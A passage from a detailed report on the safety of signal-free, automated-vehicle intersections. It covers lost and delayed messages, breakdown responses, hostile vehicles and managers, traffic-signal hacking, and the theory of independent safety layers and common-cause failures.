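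This is a better safeguard than retrying, because the sensors don't depend on the radio. But Savic and colleagues don't specify which car goes first once the cars have returned to their sensors. A stop sign or flashing red light would settle that. They also propose that cars already competing for the junction turn on a special light for other cars' cameras to detect, which reintroduces a visible signal, mounted on the cars, into a design without traffic signals.

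### Messages that arrive late

A late instruction can be more dangerous than a lost one, because the car may act on it as if it were current. In some designs the manager tells each car what speed to hold. If the instruction arrives late, the car keeps its old speed too long and reaches the junction at the wrong moment. *RIM* (Khayatian, Mehrabian and Shrivastava, 2018) describes an earlier system, Crossroads, that fixed this by synchronising the manager's and cars' clocks and stating when each instruction takes effect.

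Cars can still miss their assigned arrival times when their instructions arrive on time. Khayatian and colleagues built a one-tenth-scale junction with eight small self-driving cars, introduced errors of up to 10% in the cars' control settings, and disturbed the motors as a slope or wind might. Under Crossroads, cars were up to 3.2 car lengths from where they should have been at their assigned arrival time. For a five-metre car that is 16 metres, more than the width of the ten-metre junction in the earlier tile example.

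The replacement, RIM, gives each car an arrival time and speed and lets the car plan how to meet them. The car chooses the path with the smallest total squared acceleration and keeps correcting its position along it. Suppose a car is 15 metres away, travelling at 3 metres per second, and must arrive 4 seconds after its request at 2.5 metres per second. If the reply comes at once, the car's speed peaks at about 4.3 metres per second. If the reply takes 1.35 seconds, its speed peaks at about 4.8, but it still arrives on time. On the scale model, a car ignored any reply that took longer than 1.256 seconds, sent another request, and slowed to a stop if it was running out of road. RIM reduced the average position error 18-fold, but it can do this only for cars that still steer, brake and accelerate roughly as planned.

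If delays stay within a known limit, they cost little capacity. Liu, Nicolai-Scanio and colleagues (2020), in *Latency-Robust Control of High-Speed Signal-Free Intersections*, proved that a junction where cars from two roads alternate can pass at least

*v* / (2ε(θ + δ) + *hv*)

cars a second. Here *v* is the speed, ε is how far a car's speed may stray from the instruction, θ is the delay, δ is the time between instructions, and *h* is the minimum gap in seconds between cars from different roads. With *v* at 15 metres per second, ε at 1, δ at 1 second and *h* at 1.5 seconds, the guaranteed flow is about 2,204 cars an hour with no delay and 2,186 with a delay of a tenth of a second. The delay matters so little because the formula multiplies it by the speed error: the manager can predict where an obedient car will be, however old its last report.

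The guarantee holds only if the cars start in a safe arrangement. If even full braking can't restore the gap, the published control rule has a branch labelled "not safe" that contains no instruction, so the junction needs some other safeguard.

Sharing sensor data carries the same hazard. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) reports tests in which cars pooled what their sensors detected, and communication delay raised the collision rate by 7.9%. When messages were delayed or reported positions were wrong, some of the systems did worse than a car using only its own sensors.

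### Recent tests with missing messages

A missing message causes no more than a delay only if the design makes cars wait for it. *A Robust Cooperative Vehicle Coordination Framework for Intersection Crossing* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a manager that sends every car a new instruction each tenth of a second. When a car's position report fails to arrive, the manager estimates where the car is and keeps guiding it. The car keeps moving, so a bad estimate can cause a collision.

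With 20 cars and enough radio channels for all of them, 5.0% of runs ended in a collision. With only five channels, so that cars had to take turns reporting, 9.4% did. The collision rate for the best older method in the comparison rose from 7.0% to 13.8%. Lost reports had less effect. With ten channels, the rate stayed between 6.8% and 7.4% as the share of reports that arrived varied between 90% and 100%. Bai and colleagues had set the planner to tolerate a fairly high collision risk so that differences would show, and cars counted as colliding when their centres came within four metres, so some of these collisions may have been near misses.

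They also tried much stricter limits, with cars crossing in small batches. There were still two to four collisions in 500 runs with 20 cars. The strictest limit did slightly worse than the second-strictest because its wide margins sometimes left the planner with no workable solution. Even two collisions in 500 runs is far too many. At that rate, a busy junction would have a collision roughly every 80 minutes if 20 cars take about 19 seconds to cross, as in the main tests.

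Radio loss also tends to worsen when the junction is busiest. *SwarmDrive* (2026) simulated cars sharing information at a junction with blocked views. The share of messages lost rose from 0.6% with two cars communicating to 18.6% with eight. In separate runs with fixed loss rates, 95.3% of crossings succeeded when every message arrived, 85.9% when a fifth were lost and 76.9% when two fifths were lost.

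*SIGN-MAPPO* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its cars learned to cooperate by trial and error, and losing between 10% and 50% of the messages about their intentions hardly changed the collision rate. But 97% of the messages about their positions still got through, so each car could largely track what the others were doing. A lost request mattered most when cars on conflicting paths tried to enter a junction at the same time, which is when a rule is most needed.

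*LAST-V2X* (2026) shows the danger of losing a warning most clearly. In its simulation of three cars on a straight road, the first car braked hard while out of the third car's radio range and hidden from it by the middle car. When the middle car relayed the warning, the third car stopped safely in all ten runs. Without the relay, the third car couldn't respond until it saw the danger, and it crashed in seven of ten runs. When the middle car had no radio equipment, the third car crashed in nine of ten. The difference is large, although ten runs per case is a small sample.

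### One stopped car

A reservation intersection relies on a warning of this kind when a car breaks down. Planned near misses look like collisions, so Dresner and Stone's cars ignore vehicles they sense in the junction until the manager sends the warning.

To find out what happens when a car fails, they picked a random point in the junction and drew two invisible lines through it, one in each direction. The first car to touch either line stopped instantly, as did any car that then hit a stopped one. They ran the simulation for another 60 seconds and counted the crashed cars. Traffic was near the most the system could handle, at 5 cars a second in total with three lanes each way and 10 with six.

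Dresner and Stone compared three responses. In the first, the manager carries on as usual. In the second, it stops granting reservations, but cars that already hold one may still enter. In the third, it also broadcasts an emergency stop message, and cars that receive it stay out if they can and start trusting their sensors again. Dresner and Stone varied how many cars received the message, and repeated the tests with a third as much traffic, 5% human drivers, and traffic lights for those drivers.

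| Average number of cars crashed | 3 lanes | 6 lanes | 3 lanes, 5% human | 6 lanes, 5% human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager carries on | 27.9 | 90.9 | 19.3 | 49.3 |
| Manager stops granting reservations | 2.63 | 3.23 | 2.23 | 2.35 |
| Also sends stop message, 20% receive it | 2.44 | 3.15 | 2.07 | 2.29 |
| Also sends stop message, 60% receive it | 1.89 | 2.69 | 1.72 | 1.98 |
| Also sends stop message, all receive it | 1.36 | 1.77 | 1.22 | 1.50 |

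With no response to a crash, cars kept driving into the wreckage until it filled the junction and extended into the approach lanes. With six lanes, cars were still crashing a minute later. Refusing new reservations accounted for most of the improvement, cutting the number of crashed cars by a factor of 28. When every car also received the stop message, 60% of incidents with six lanes and 75% with three involved only the car that Dresner and Stone had deliberately stopped.

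Crashes also became less violent. As a rough measure of damage, Dresner and Stone added up the squares of the speeds at which cars hit something. Refusing reservations cut this total by a factor of more than 25, and the stop message halved it again. The message helped almost immediately, while refusing reservations alone made no difference for about three seconds, until the first refused cars would otherwise have reached the junction.

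Telling every car to stop where it is, the obvious response, turned out to be worse because cars that would have cleared the junction became obstacles for others to hit. The cars therefore keep going unless they detect a collision coming. Stopping everyone is the safe state for a traffic signal, but it may not be safe when cars are already in each other's paths.

These results assume that the crashed car alerts the manager immediately with an automatic distress call, triggered by something like an airbag sensor. Dresner and Stone also tested delayed calls. With a five-second delay, about as many cars crashed as when the manager reacted immediately but no car received the stop message. For short delays, each second did as much harm as a further 20% of cars missing the message, and the two effects were additive.

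Several seconds is a realistic delay. A car that loses power and rolls to a halt would not trigger an airbag sensor. Cars can send a "done" message after crossing, but it is optional, and the manager might not detect its absence until well after the incident. Cameras at the junction could find a stopped car without a message from it, though Dresner and Stone expected them to be slower than a distress call.

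### Fewer crashes against bigger ones

Dresner and Stone argue that the system would still be safer than roads today. They cite a 2002 report for the US Federal Highway Administration that blamed drivers for over 95% of accidents. If automated cars eliminate those, only 5% remain, and these can each involve a few more cars without cancelling the benefit. The number of crashed cars, compared with today, is

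share of accidents remaining × cars per accident,

provided that an accident today involves one car. For six lanes, this gives:

| Response to a stopped car | Cars per accident | Crashed cars, if 5% of accidents remain (today = 1) | Cut in accidents needed to match today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager carries on | 90.9 | 4.5 | 98.9% |
| Manager stops granting reservations | 3.23 | 0.16 | 69% |
| All cars also receive stop message | 1.77 | 0.09 | 44% |

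Dresner and Stone called the system unsuitable for deployment without these safety measures, a conclusion that follows from their numbers. With either measure working, far fewer cars would crash than today. With neither, four and a half times as many cars would crash as today, even if the system eliminated every accident caused by drivers.

Assuming one car per accident makes the system look worse, since collisions at junctions usually involve at least two cars, and counting two would halve every figure in the third column. The 5% assumption makes it look better, because it covers vehicle failures and bad roads at the rates found among human drivers but leaves out any failures that automation might add, such as faulty software in the cars or the manager.

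The comparison with today also overstates the safety benefit of removing the lights, because automated cars would reduce accidents at a junction with lights too. If each remaining accident there still involved one car, the number of crashed cars would be 0.05 times today's, compared with 0.16 or 0.09 times without the lights. On these figures, removing the lights would roughly double or triple the number of crashed cars in exchange for shorter delays. The true ratio is unknown because Dresner and Stone did not simulate breakdowns among automated cars at an ordinary signal.

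### Rescue by the same manager

The intersection manager carries out both safety measures, so they are not an independent layer in this report's sense. The program that grants reservations must also stop granting them, and the radio link that carries confirmations must also carry the distress call and the stop message.

This does not matter if the manager loses power. It can then send no confirmations, and no car may enter without one, so the result resembles the second response, with about three crashed cars. The dangerous failure is a manager that keeps granting reservations after it should have stopped, because its software has frozen in that state, its receiver has failed or its record of the junction is wrong.

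A small number of such failures would undo the benefit. If the rescue failed in one breakdown out of five, the average breakdown would involve about 21 cars, and slightly more cars would crash than today. Even fewer failures would be enough if the manager's own faults caused accidents, since the rescue would probably fail at the same moment. Each of those accidents would involve 90.9 cars, so fewer than one for every hundred accidents today would cancel the benefit. These figures assume that the manager doesn't react for a full minute, which is a worst case, but they show how much safety depends on one program.

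A signal has its conflict monitor for this purpose. The nearest equivalent in a reservation system would be the cars' own sensors, which are independent of the manager but aren't used as a safeguard until the manager's message arrives. Savic and colleagues leave that safeguard on. Dresner and Stone could do the same only by spacing cars far enough apart that the sensors no longer register a normal crossing as a collision.

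Keeping the cars' own collision avoidance might reduce capacity less than one would expect. When Khayatian and colleagues simulated a junction with three lanes on each road, removing an extra ten metres in front of and behind every car raised the number of cars it could handle by at most 8%, and by at most 5% with single lanes. They had added the space to allow for position errors. Their traffic also appears to have been light, so the gain could be much larger at rush hour. If it stayed anywhere near 8%, it would be too small to justify switching off the cars' own collision avoidance.

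## Experiments with dishonest and hostile vehicles

Lost messages and burst tyres are accidents, but a vehicle can also send false messages that arrive on time and look normal. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated run in which a stationary car reported a speed of 46 metres per second (about 166 kilometres an hour). The car behind was barely moving, but its program used the report to set a target speed of 18 metres per second (about 65 kilometres an hour). Two seconds later, the car hit the stationary one at about 24 kilometres an hour.

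A rogue vehicle is one that lies to the others or departs from its assigned path, by fault or by intent. A vehicle can depart from its path without sending any false messages, for example by reserving a passage and then driving somewhere else.

### Why a valid signature is not enough

The usual first defence is authentication. Each car signs its messages with a digital key, and a certificate ties that key to a registered device. A receiver can then confirm that a registered device sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way.

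This keeps out unregistered senders, but a registered car can still send false data. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks* (Huang, Wong et al., 2020) points out that a car's own radio can sign a false position or speed, and the message will pass the identity check. *NWADE* (Kang, Yu et al., 2022) makes the same point about a car that an attacker takes over after it has authenticated. The signature may help investigators find the car after a crash, but it can't prevent the crash. Reputation scores have a similar weakness, because the attacker may pick a car with a good record.

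Gaber and colleagues measured how false messages affect traffic. They simulated 1,870 cars for an hour, made a fifth of them attackers, and set 150 of the honest cars to act on the messages they received. The attackers sent 76 kinds of false message in nine groups, such as false speeds, false positions and vehicles that did not exist. There were 66 collisions with no attack and 105 when attackers sent false speeds and related motion data. In 17 of those 105, a car was acting on a false message at the time. The other eight groups each produced between 60 and 76 collisions, and all nine together produced 66. Each case ran only once, on one road network, so the small differences mean little, but the increase of 39 collisions from false motion data is harder to attribute to chance.

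Message security was off in these runs, but it would not have stopped a registered car from lying about its speed. Gaber and colleagues also disabled the simulator's check that a car is following at a safe speed in the 150 cars whenever a message-based command was active. A real car with radar would presumably not have accelerated into a stationary vehicle. The collision figures therefore describe cars that follow messages over their own sensors, as Dresner and Stone's cars do inside the junction.

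The runs also showed a false message affecting a car that never received it. A stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating. An honest car behind it began to move and truthfully broadcast its new speed. About a second later, another honest car acted on that broadcast and began to move too. A filter that compared every message with reality would not have flagged the broadcast that set the last car moving.

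### How many honest cars an agreement needs

Cars that negotiate without a manager have to agree on who goes first, but a dishonest car can tell different cars different things. Computer scientists call this the Byzantine generals problem. They proved in 1980 that if messages are unsigned, the honest participants can be sure of agreeing only when more than two thirds of all participants are honest. A group therefore needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to withstand *f* liars.

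An example with three cars shows why one liar can leave honest cars acting on different plans. Car A announces to B and C whether it will go first or wait. A tells B it will go first, but C tells B that A promised to wait. Either A told B and C different things or C is misreporting what A said, and B can't tell which. If C is the liar, B has to believe A, because honest cars must be able to rely on an honest announcement. Since B can't tell the two cases apart, it must always believe what A told it directly. C, when honest, needs the same rule. But if A is the liar, this rule leads B to expect A to go first and C to expect A to wait.

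If messages are unsigned, it takes four cars to withstand one liar, seven to withstand two, and ten to withstand three. A quiet junction may have only two or three cars within range, which is too few to withstand even one. This is a problem for VanMiddlesworth and colleagues' system, which they designed for quiet junctions. The cars could all brake whenever their information conflicts, but then one liar could delay them all indefinitely.

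Signatures remove the two-thirds limit, provided that messages arrive in time. C can no longer misquote A, and if A signs two contradictory announcements, B and C can compare them and detect the contradiction. But signatures only help the honest cars agree on what A said. If A signs a single false position and sends it to everyone, they will all agree on the wrong position, and someone has to measure where A is to discover the error.

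### R2IM: cameras and room to stop

A junction can make that measurement with its own cameras. *R2IM* (Khayatian, Dedinsky and colleagues, 2020) adds such cameras to the group's earlier system, RIM, in which the manager gives each car an arrival time and speed. *Safe and Robust Cooperative Algorithm for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Khayatian, 2021) gives the proof and tests in full.

R2IM counts a car as rogue once it is more than a set distance from where it should be, so the manager doesn't need to identify the cause. The definition covers a car that suddenly accelerates towards the junction, one that stops abruptly inside it, and one that leaves by a different exit from the one it requested. It assumes that the car stays on the road.

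1. The cameras estimate where each car is, and the manager compares this with the position it expects.
2. If the difference is too large, the manager declares an emergency and rejects all new requests. It broadcasts continually whether or not there is an emergency.
3. A car that receives the warning brakes if it can still stop before the junction. Otherwise it continues as planned.
4. A car that receives no broadcast within a set time assumes there is an emergency and does the same.

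The last step corrects a weakness in Dresner and Stone's design, where a car that misses the stop message enters the intersection. With this step, a car that misses the message acts as if it had received it.

The place where a car can no longer stop in time is its point of no return. Its distance from the junction is

*v*²/(2*a*) + *L*/2 + ρ*v*ₘₐₓ.

The first term is the braking distance at speed *v* and braking rate *a*. The second is half the car's length, because the system tracks the car's centre. The third is the distance a car at top speed travels during ρ, the time between a car going rogue and the others reacting. Khayatian's full-size simulation used cars five metres long with a top speed of 20.1 metres per second and braking of 7 metres per second squared. If ρ is 0.2 seconds, the point of no return at top speed is about 35 metres from the junction.

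The manager spaces the cars by two rules:

- When one car reaches its point of no return, the next car in the crossing order must be too far away to reach the junction before the first has left it, even at top speed.
- When the first car leaves the junction, the next must still be able to stop short of it.

With lanes 3.5 metres wide, a car going straight on in this example takes about 2.2 seconds to clear the junction after passing its point of no return. Under the first rule, the next car must then be at least 49 metres away. Under the second rule, the junction stays empty for about 1.8 seconds between cars.

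### What the proof covers

Khayatian proves that no collision can happen inside the junction if at most one car is rogue at a time. Two cases matter most.

In the first case, a rogue car accelerates and tries to enter the junction early. If the car due before it has not yet passed its point of no return, that car receives the warning and stops. If that car has already passed the point, the first spacing rule guarantees that the rogue car was too far away at that moment to catch it. Khayatian instead divides this case by the rogue car's distance from the junction. One half of that argument doesn't follow as printed, but the spacing rules do support the conclusion.

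In the second, a car stops inside the junction or turns the wrong way. The next car can still stop, because the second rule keeps it from passing its point of no return until the junction is clear.

The guarantee applies only inside the junction. On the approach roads, a rogue car can still steer into the opposite lane and hit someone. The guarantee also doesn't cover two rogues at once, such as one car that stops in the junction and another that ignores the warning. Two simultaneous breakdowns would be a rare coincidence, but an attacker who can control one car can probably control another of the same model.

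### Tests and cost

Khayatian tested R2IM on a model junction with cars one-tenth of full size. Two cars were due to cross, and Khayatian made the second accelerate at a different moment in each run, in steps of a tenth of a second. The distance between them never fell below half a metre, which is five metres at full scale. In a full-size simulation, it stayed above ten metres. Another simulation injected 500 faults at random over 20 hours of traffic. Khayatian counted 110 that could have caused an accident, but none did. These runs stayed within the proof's assumptions, so they mainly confirm that the program does what the proof requires. They provide little evidence of how often a real junction would break those assumptions.

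In the scale tests, the manager and the cars all got their position data from one motion-capture system. Khayatian added random errors of up to ten centimetres to imitate ordinary cameras. But if the shared system had misplaced a car, the car and the manager would have had the same error, and comparing their data might not have revealed it. At a real junction, the cameras would have to be separate from the equipment the cars use to find their own position.

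The spacing greatly reduces capacity. R2IM let fewer cars through than RIM at every traffic level tested. It did better than a fixed-time traffic light only up to about 0.05 cars a second in each lane, or 180 an hour, and above that the light let more through. Capacity falls partly because a rogue car may take any exit, so the published rules separate each car from the one before it even when their planned paths don't cross. Letting cars through in batches, as Tachet and colleagues proposed, might recover some of the loss, but Khayatian did not test this.

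Khayatian accepts the loss because R2IM prevents accidents that a traffic light can't. This is a fair point, since a light doesn't protect other cars from one that runs a red. But the case for removing lights is that it saves time, and at this junction most of the saving depended on trusting every car. Without that trust, an ordinary light could carry more traffic on all but quiet roads.

R2IM restores safety by adding cameras outside the cars, which don't rely on what the cars report. The cameras are not independent of the manager, however, because it compares the positions, declares the emergency and sends the broadcast. An attacker who controlled the manager could keep broadcasting that all was well.

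### NWADE: cars that check the manager

Kang and colleagues designed NWADE (Neighborhood Watch for Attack Detection and Evacuation) to also handle a hostile manager. They consider four threats, in order of the attacker's power: one rogue vehicle, several working together, a hostile manager, and a hostile manager working with several vehicles.

The manager sends every car the travel plans of all the cars in each batch, together with a signature and a digital fingerprint of the previous batch. Each car checks the signature and the fingerprint, then calculates whether any of the plans would cause a collision. The manager can't secretly give two cars conflicting plans, because both cars hold the full list. If a check fails, the car stops trusting the manager, pulls over or leaves by the safest route it can find, and warns the others. The other cars can repeat the calculation themselves instead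 of relying on the warning.

Each car also compares its neighbours' movements, measured by its own sensors, with their published plans. If a neighbour strays too far from its plan, the car reports it to the manager. The manager checks with cameras if it has them. Otherwise it asks the cars around the suspect and accepts the majority's answer. It begins moving traffic out of danger at once, then asks a second group of cars in case the first was lying. If the manager doesn't answer a report, the car that sent it assumes the manager is hostile and acts alone.

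Kang and colleagues simulated between 20 and 120 cars a minute at several kinds of junction, with up to ten attackers. They ran each attack ten times, so the percentages are rough:

| Attackers | Real violations detected | False claims about a vehicle that made cars evacuate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 vehicles | 100% | 0% |
| 10 vehicles | 100% | 5% |
| Manager and 1 to 3 vehicles | Over 80% | 0% |
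| Manager and 5 vehicles | Over 80% | 9% |
| Manager and 10 vehicles | Over 80% | 14% |

False claims that the manager had issued conflicting plans never caused an evacuation, because a car can settle a dispute about the plans by calculation, whatever the other cars say. For claims about a vehicle beyond the range of its sensors, a car has to rely on other cars' reports, so the number of liars matters.

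Detection took less than 0.36 seconds, during which a car at the simulated limit of 80 kilometres an hour travels eight metres. Kang and colleagues consider this fast enough for other cars to avoid the rogue vehicle. But at the simulation's maximum braking rate, a car at that speed needs about 82 metres to stop, so it may not have room to stop even after a prompt warning. The experiments measured detection and false alarms, and Kang and colleagues do not report how many collisions the system prevented. NWADE hardly reduced the flow of traffic, probably because it does not add gaps as R2IM does.

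### When attackers outnumber honest cars

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who form the majority on a stretch of road can vote down a true report. They argue that this is extremely unlikely. If an attacker has a 10% chance of controlling a given car and having it in the right place, the chance of getting the 11 cars needed for a majority of 20 is 0.1¹¹, or one in a hundred billion.

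This calculation assumes that each car is taken over independently. But cars of one make often run the same software, so a single flaw could expose all of them in a common-cause failure. If an attacker could use such a flaw in every car of a make that accounts for half the traffic, the attacker's cars would outnumber the others in about 41% of random groups of 20. If the make accounted for 30% of the traffic, the figure would be nearly 2%. These figures are also very rough, but both are far higher than one in a hundred billion. At a junction with three cars, the attacker would need to control only two to have a majority.

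A simple majority is also a weaker requirement than the Byzantine bound. Among 20 cars, the honest ones are still a majority with up to nine attackers, and a trustworthy manager can count the votes and announce the result. If the manager is hostile, each car has to count the votes itself, and attackers can send different reports to different cars. Unless the reports are signed, the 20 cars can then be sure of agreeing only if at most six are lying.

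### Detecting a lie from a car's movements

A car can also check whether the messages it receives are consistent with the motion of the vehicle ahead. *Detection of Cyber-Attacks in Collaborative Intersection Control* (Keijzer, Jarmolowitz and Ferrari, 2021) does this with a state observer, a program that predicts how the distance and relative speed between two cars should change if the messages are true. The program raises an alarm if the sensor measurements differ from this prediction by more than sensor noise and errors in the model can explain.

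In one simulation, two cars approached a junction where they would collide unless they coordinated. After half a second, an attacker began altering the messages from the first car, and the second gradually came too close. The observer gave a steady alarm 0.32 seconds after the attack began, and the cars collided 4.3 seconds after it began. An earlier version of the method took 2.23 seconds to give the alarm. A car at the leader's speed of 8 metres per second needs about 2.7 seconds to stop with moderate braking, so the new method's four seconds or so of warning would be enough and the old method's two would not. Neither version braked the car, so the simulation shows only that there was time to react.

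Keijzer and colleagues proved that the new method never raises a false alarm as long as noise and model errors stay within known limits. As a result, it can miss small or brief falsehoods. It also needs measurements of a car on another road, which may be hidden behind a building. Keijzer and colleagues would get these measurements from sideways-facing sensors or roadside equipment.

If the system can tell which cars are suspect, it could add extra spacing only around those. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, have a roadside coordinator give each car a trust score,

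*R*/(*R* + *P* + *h*),

where *R* is the evidence of good behaviour, *P* is the evidence of bad behaviour and *h* is a constant. Old evidence gradually loses weight. With *h* at 2, a car with 8 points of good evidence and none of bad scores 0.8. One serious violation worth 10 points halves the score to 0.4. When the car due ahead has a low score, the following car must also keep clear of the one before that, and so on back to a car with a high score. An invented vehicle therefore can't hide a real one.

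But Ahmad and colleagues assume that the coordinator is trustworthy, so they leave out attacks by the coordinator itself, which could do the most harm. They also assume that attackers avoid collisions to protect themselves, which leaves out an attacker who controls somebody else's car remotely and would not be hurt in a crash.

### Traffic signals are vulnerable too

Defenders of removal can reply that cities already rely on signals with poor security, and the evidence supports them. Ghena and colleagues, the University of Michigan team whose break-in the first section described, gained access to a network of almost a hundred signals from a single point. They recommended basic precautions such as encrypting the radio links, replacing factory passwords and keeping software up to date. When they told the maker of the controllers about the flaws, it replied that it had followed the industry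 standard and that "it is that standard which does not include security". Five years later, Ning, Zhang and Remias (2019) found in *Understanding the Security of Traffic Signal Infrastructure* that people with physical or remote access could still easily manipulate signals in service.

The conflict monitor prevented the intruders from showing conflicting greens, and it would also have been triggered if they had made a yellow or red too short. It would not have caught subtle timing changes across a city, which would be harder to notice than a junction stuck on red. An attacker who opened the roadside cabinet could remove the monitor and show green on all sides, but would have to visit each junction and do this in full view of the street.

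Ghena and colleagues note that the monitor was meant for safety, and that it protects against attackers only because its engineers were unusually conservative. In another device they studied, the controller's software could override the electronic safety controls. A natural fault would be unlikely to trigger the override, but an attacker could trigger it on purpose. They conclude that a fail-safe circuit must be completely isolated from the software it guards against.

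Attackers can also target connected traffic signals, which adjust their timing to data from cars. Huang and colleagues simulated sending false data to I-SIG, one such system that engineers have also tried on real roads. The simulated attacker had to infer from I-SIG's behaviour how it made decisions. Adding one false vehicle at each decision raised total delay by 19% over five hours, and adding up to ten raised it by 23%. The researchers suggest screening out data from vehicles that move abnormally.

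Even when it received false data, I-SIG could not show conflicting greens, or make a green shorter than its minimum or longer than its maximum, because separate hardware enforces those limits. The attacker could therefore only delay traffic.

### The worst outcomes compared

The studies used different roads and attacks, so only the kinds of harm are comparable:

| System and attacker | Worst result reported | What limited the harm |
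|---|---|---|
| Conventional signals, remote intruder | Jams, or flashing lights at many junctions | Conflict monitor |
| Connected signals, false vehicle data | 23% more delay | Conflict monitor and fixed timing limits |
| R2IM, one rogue vehicle | No collision in the junction, but long gaps between cars | Cameras and room to stop |
| NWADE, hostile manager and vehicles | Miss rate of up to 20% | Other cars' calculations and sensors |
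| Cars that put messages before their sensors | 105 collisions an hour instead of 66 | Little, as the safe-speed check was off |

A remote attack on signals mostly causes delays. A delay can still kill someone, for instance by holding up an ambulance, and drivers also have accidents at flashing lights. In a system without signals, a false message can make two moving cars collide, and a hostile manager could do this to many cars at once. In Dresner and Stone's simulated breakdowns, up to 91 cars crashed when the manager failed to react, which suggests how bad such an attack could be.

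Traffic signals compare less well with R2IM when the threat is a single rogue vehicle. A car under an attacker's control can run a red light and hit someone who has a green. R2IM prevented that kind of collision in its tests, and a plain traffic light would not. But the protection comes from the cameras, the warning broadcast and the gaps between cars, none of which requires a city to remove its lights. A junction could keep its signals and conflict monitor, watch for rogue vehicles with cameras, and warn automated cars to stop. Khayatian compared R2IM with a light without these additions, so the tests can't show whether removing the signal made the junction safer.

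## The theory of independent safety layers

Traffic engineers back up the signal controller with a conflict monitor. This is defence in depth, the use of several safety layers so that one failure does not cause an accident. The psychologist James Reason pictured the layers as slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice are the conditions in which that layer fails, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

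### The multiplication argument

Suppose a safety layer fails on one in every 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to act), and a second layer behind it fails at the same rate. If the failures are independent, both layers fail on the same demand once in 1,000 × 1,000, or once in a million.

Several poor layers can therefore do better than one good one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares a single layer that fails once in 100 demands with ten layers that each fail once in ten. If the ten fail independently, they fail together once in ten billion demands. If they always fail on the same demands, they fail together once in ten, so nine of them add no protection.

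By the same arithmetic, removing one of the two layers makes an accident 1,000 times as likely on each demand. But if demands are rare, the city may still go years without an accident, so the removal can look harmless.

### Failures with a shared cause

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several layers at once. For example, a power cut at a junction can disable the lamps, the controller and the flasher. In their lecture slides, *Chapter 10. Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen warn that such failures can defeat the purpose of redundancy. They credit the nuclear industry with leading the study of the problem, beginning with a US reactor safety study in 1975.

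The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model. If each of two similar layers fails with probability *p* on a demand, and a share β of those failures come from causes that disable both, then

probability that both fail = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

The first term covers failures from shared causes, and the second covers unrelated failures that coincide. With *p* at one in 1,000 and β at 5%, the first term is 50 in a million and the second is about 0.9 in a million. The two layers therefore fail together about 51 times in a million demands, compared with once if their failures were independent.

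The table gives the result for other values of β. For three layers, it assumes that a shared cause disables all of them.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two layers fail together, per million demands | Three layers fail together, per million demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 5% | 51 | 50 |
| 20% | 201 | 200 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With β at 5%, adding a third layer of the same kind prevents less than one joint failure per million demands, while halving β to 2.5% prevents about 25. Spending money on making two layers different from each other can therefore prevent far more joint failures than spending it on another copy.

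In this model, removing a layer also raises the risk of an accident by a smaller factor. With β at 5%, going from two layers to one makes accidents about 20 times as likely, whereas simple multiplication predicts 1,000 times. Removing a layer that almost always fails at the same time as its neighbour adds little risk. In Dresner and Stone's reservation system, β is close to 100% for faults in the intersection manager, because the manager also runs the rescue.

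### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Separate power supplies and wiring do not protect against design mistakes. In N-version programming, one proposed remedy, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and follows the majority. This is as reliable as multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would predict only if the versions fail independently.

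In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. Each program had to examine simulated radar points, check 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use any reference books but were told not to discuss the project with one another.

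Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 results for an input differed from the reference program's.

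Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct answers on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Programs failed on the same inputs even when the students who wrote them were in different states. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Californian program failed on all of those inputs too. If the two programs had failed independently, they would most likely have had no failures in common.

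About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and some of these shared faults came from gaps in the students' understanding. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

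Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating it. They had concluded that the method may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it never works, and they limited the result to the problem they had tested.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why separately written programs fail together even if their programmers share nothing. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably a hard one, so another program is more likely to fail on it too.

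Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random tenth of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000 overall. Both fail on a hard input with probability 1/10 × 1/10, so across all inputs they fail together once in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate for independent failures. In general, the chance that both fail is *p*² plus the variance of the failure probability across inputs, where *p* is each program's overall failure rate. Multiplying the two programs' failure rates is therefore correct only if every input is equally hard.

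Even independent safety layers can fail together for the same reason. Fog, for example, makes a junction harder to see for both cameras and people. Separating the equipment removes many shared causes of failure, but a difficult situation can still affect every layer.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They generated 69 programs using combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those 48 never failed in the million-input run.

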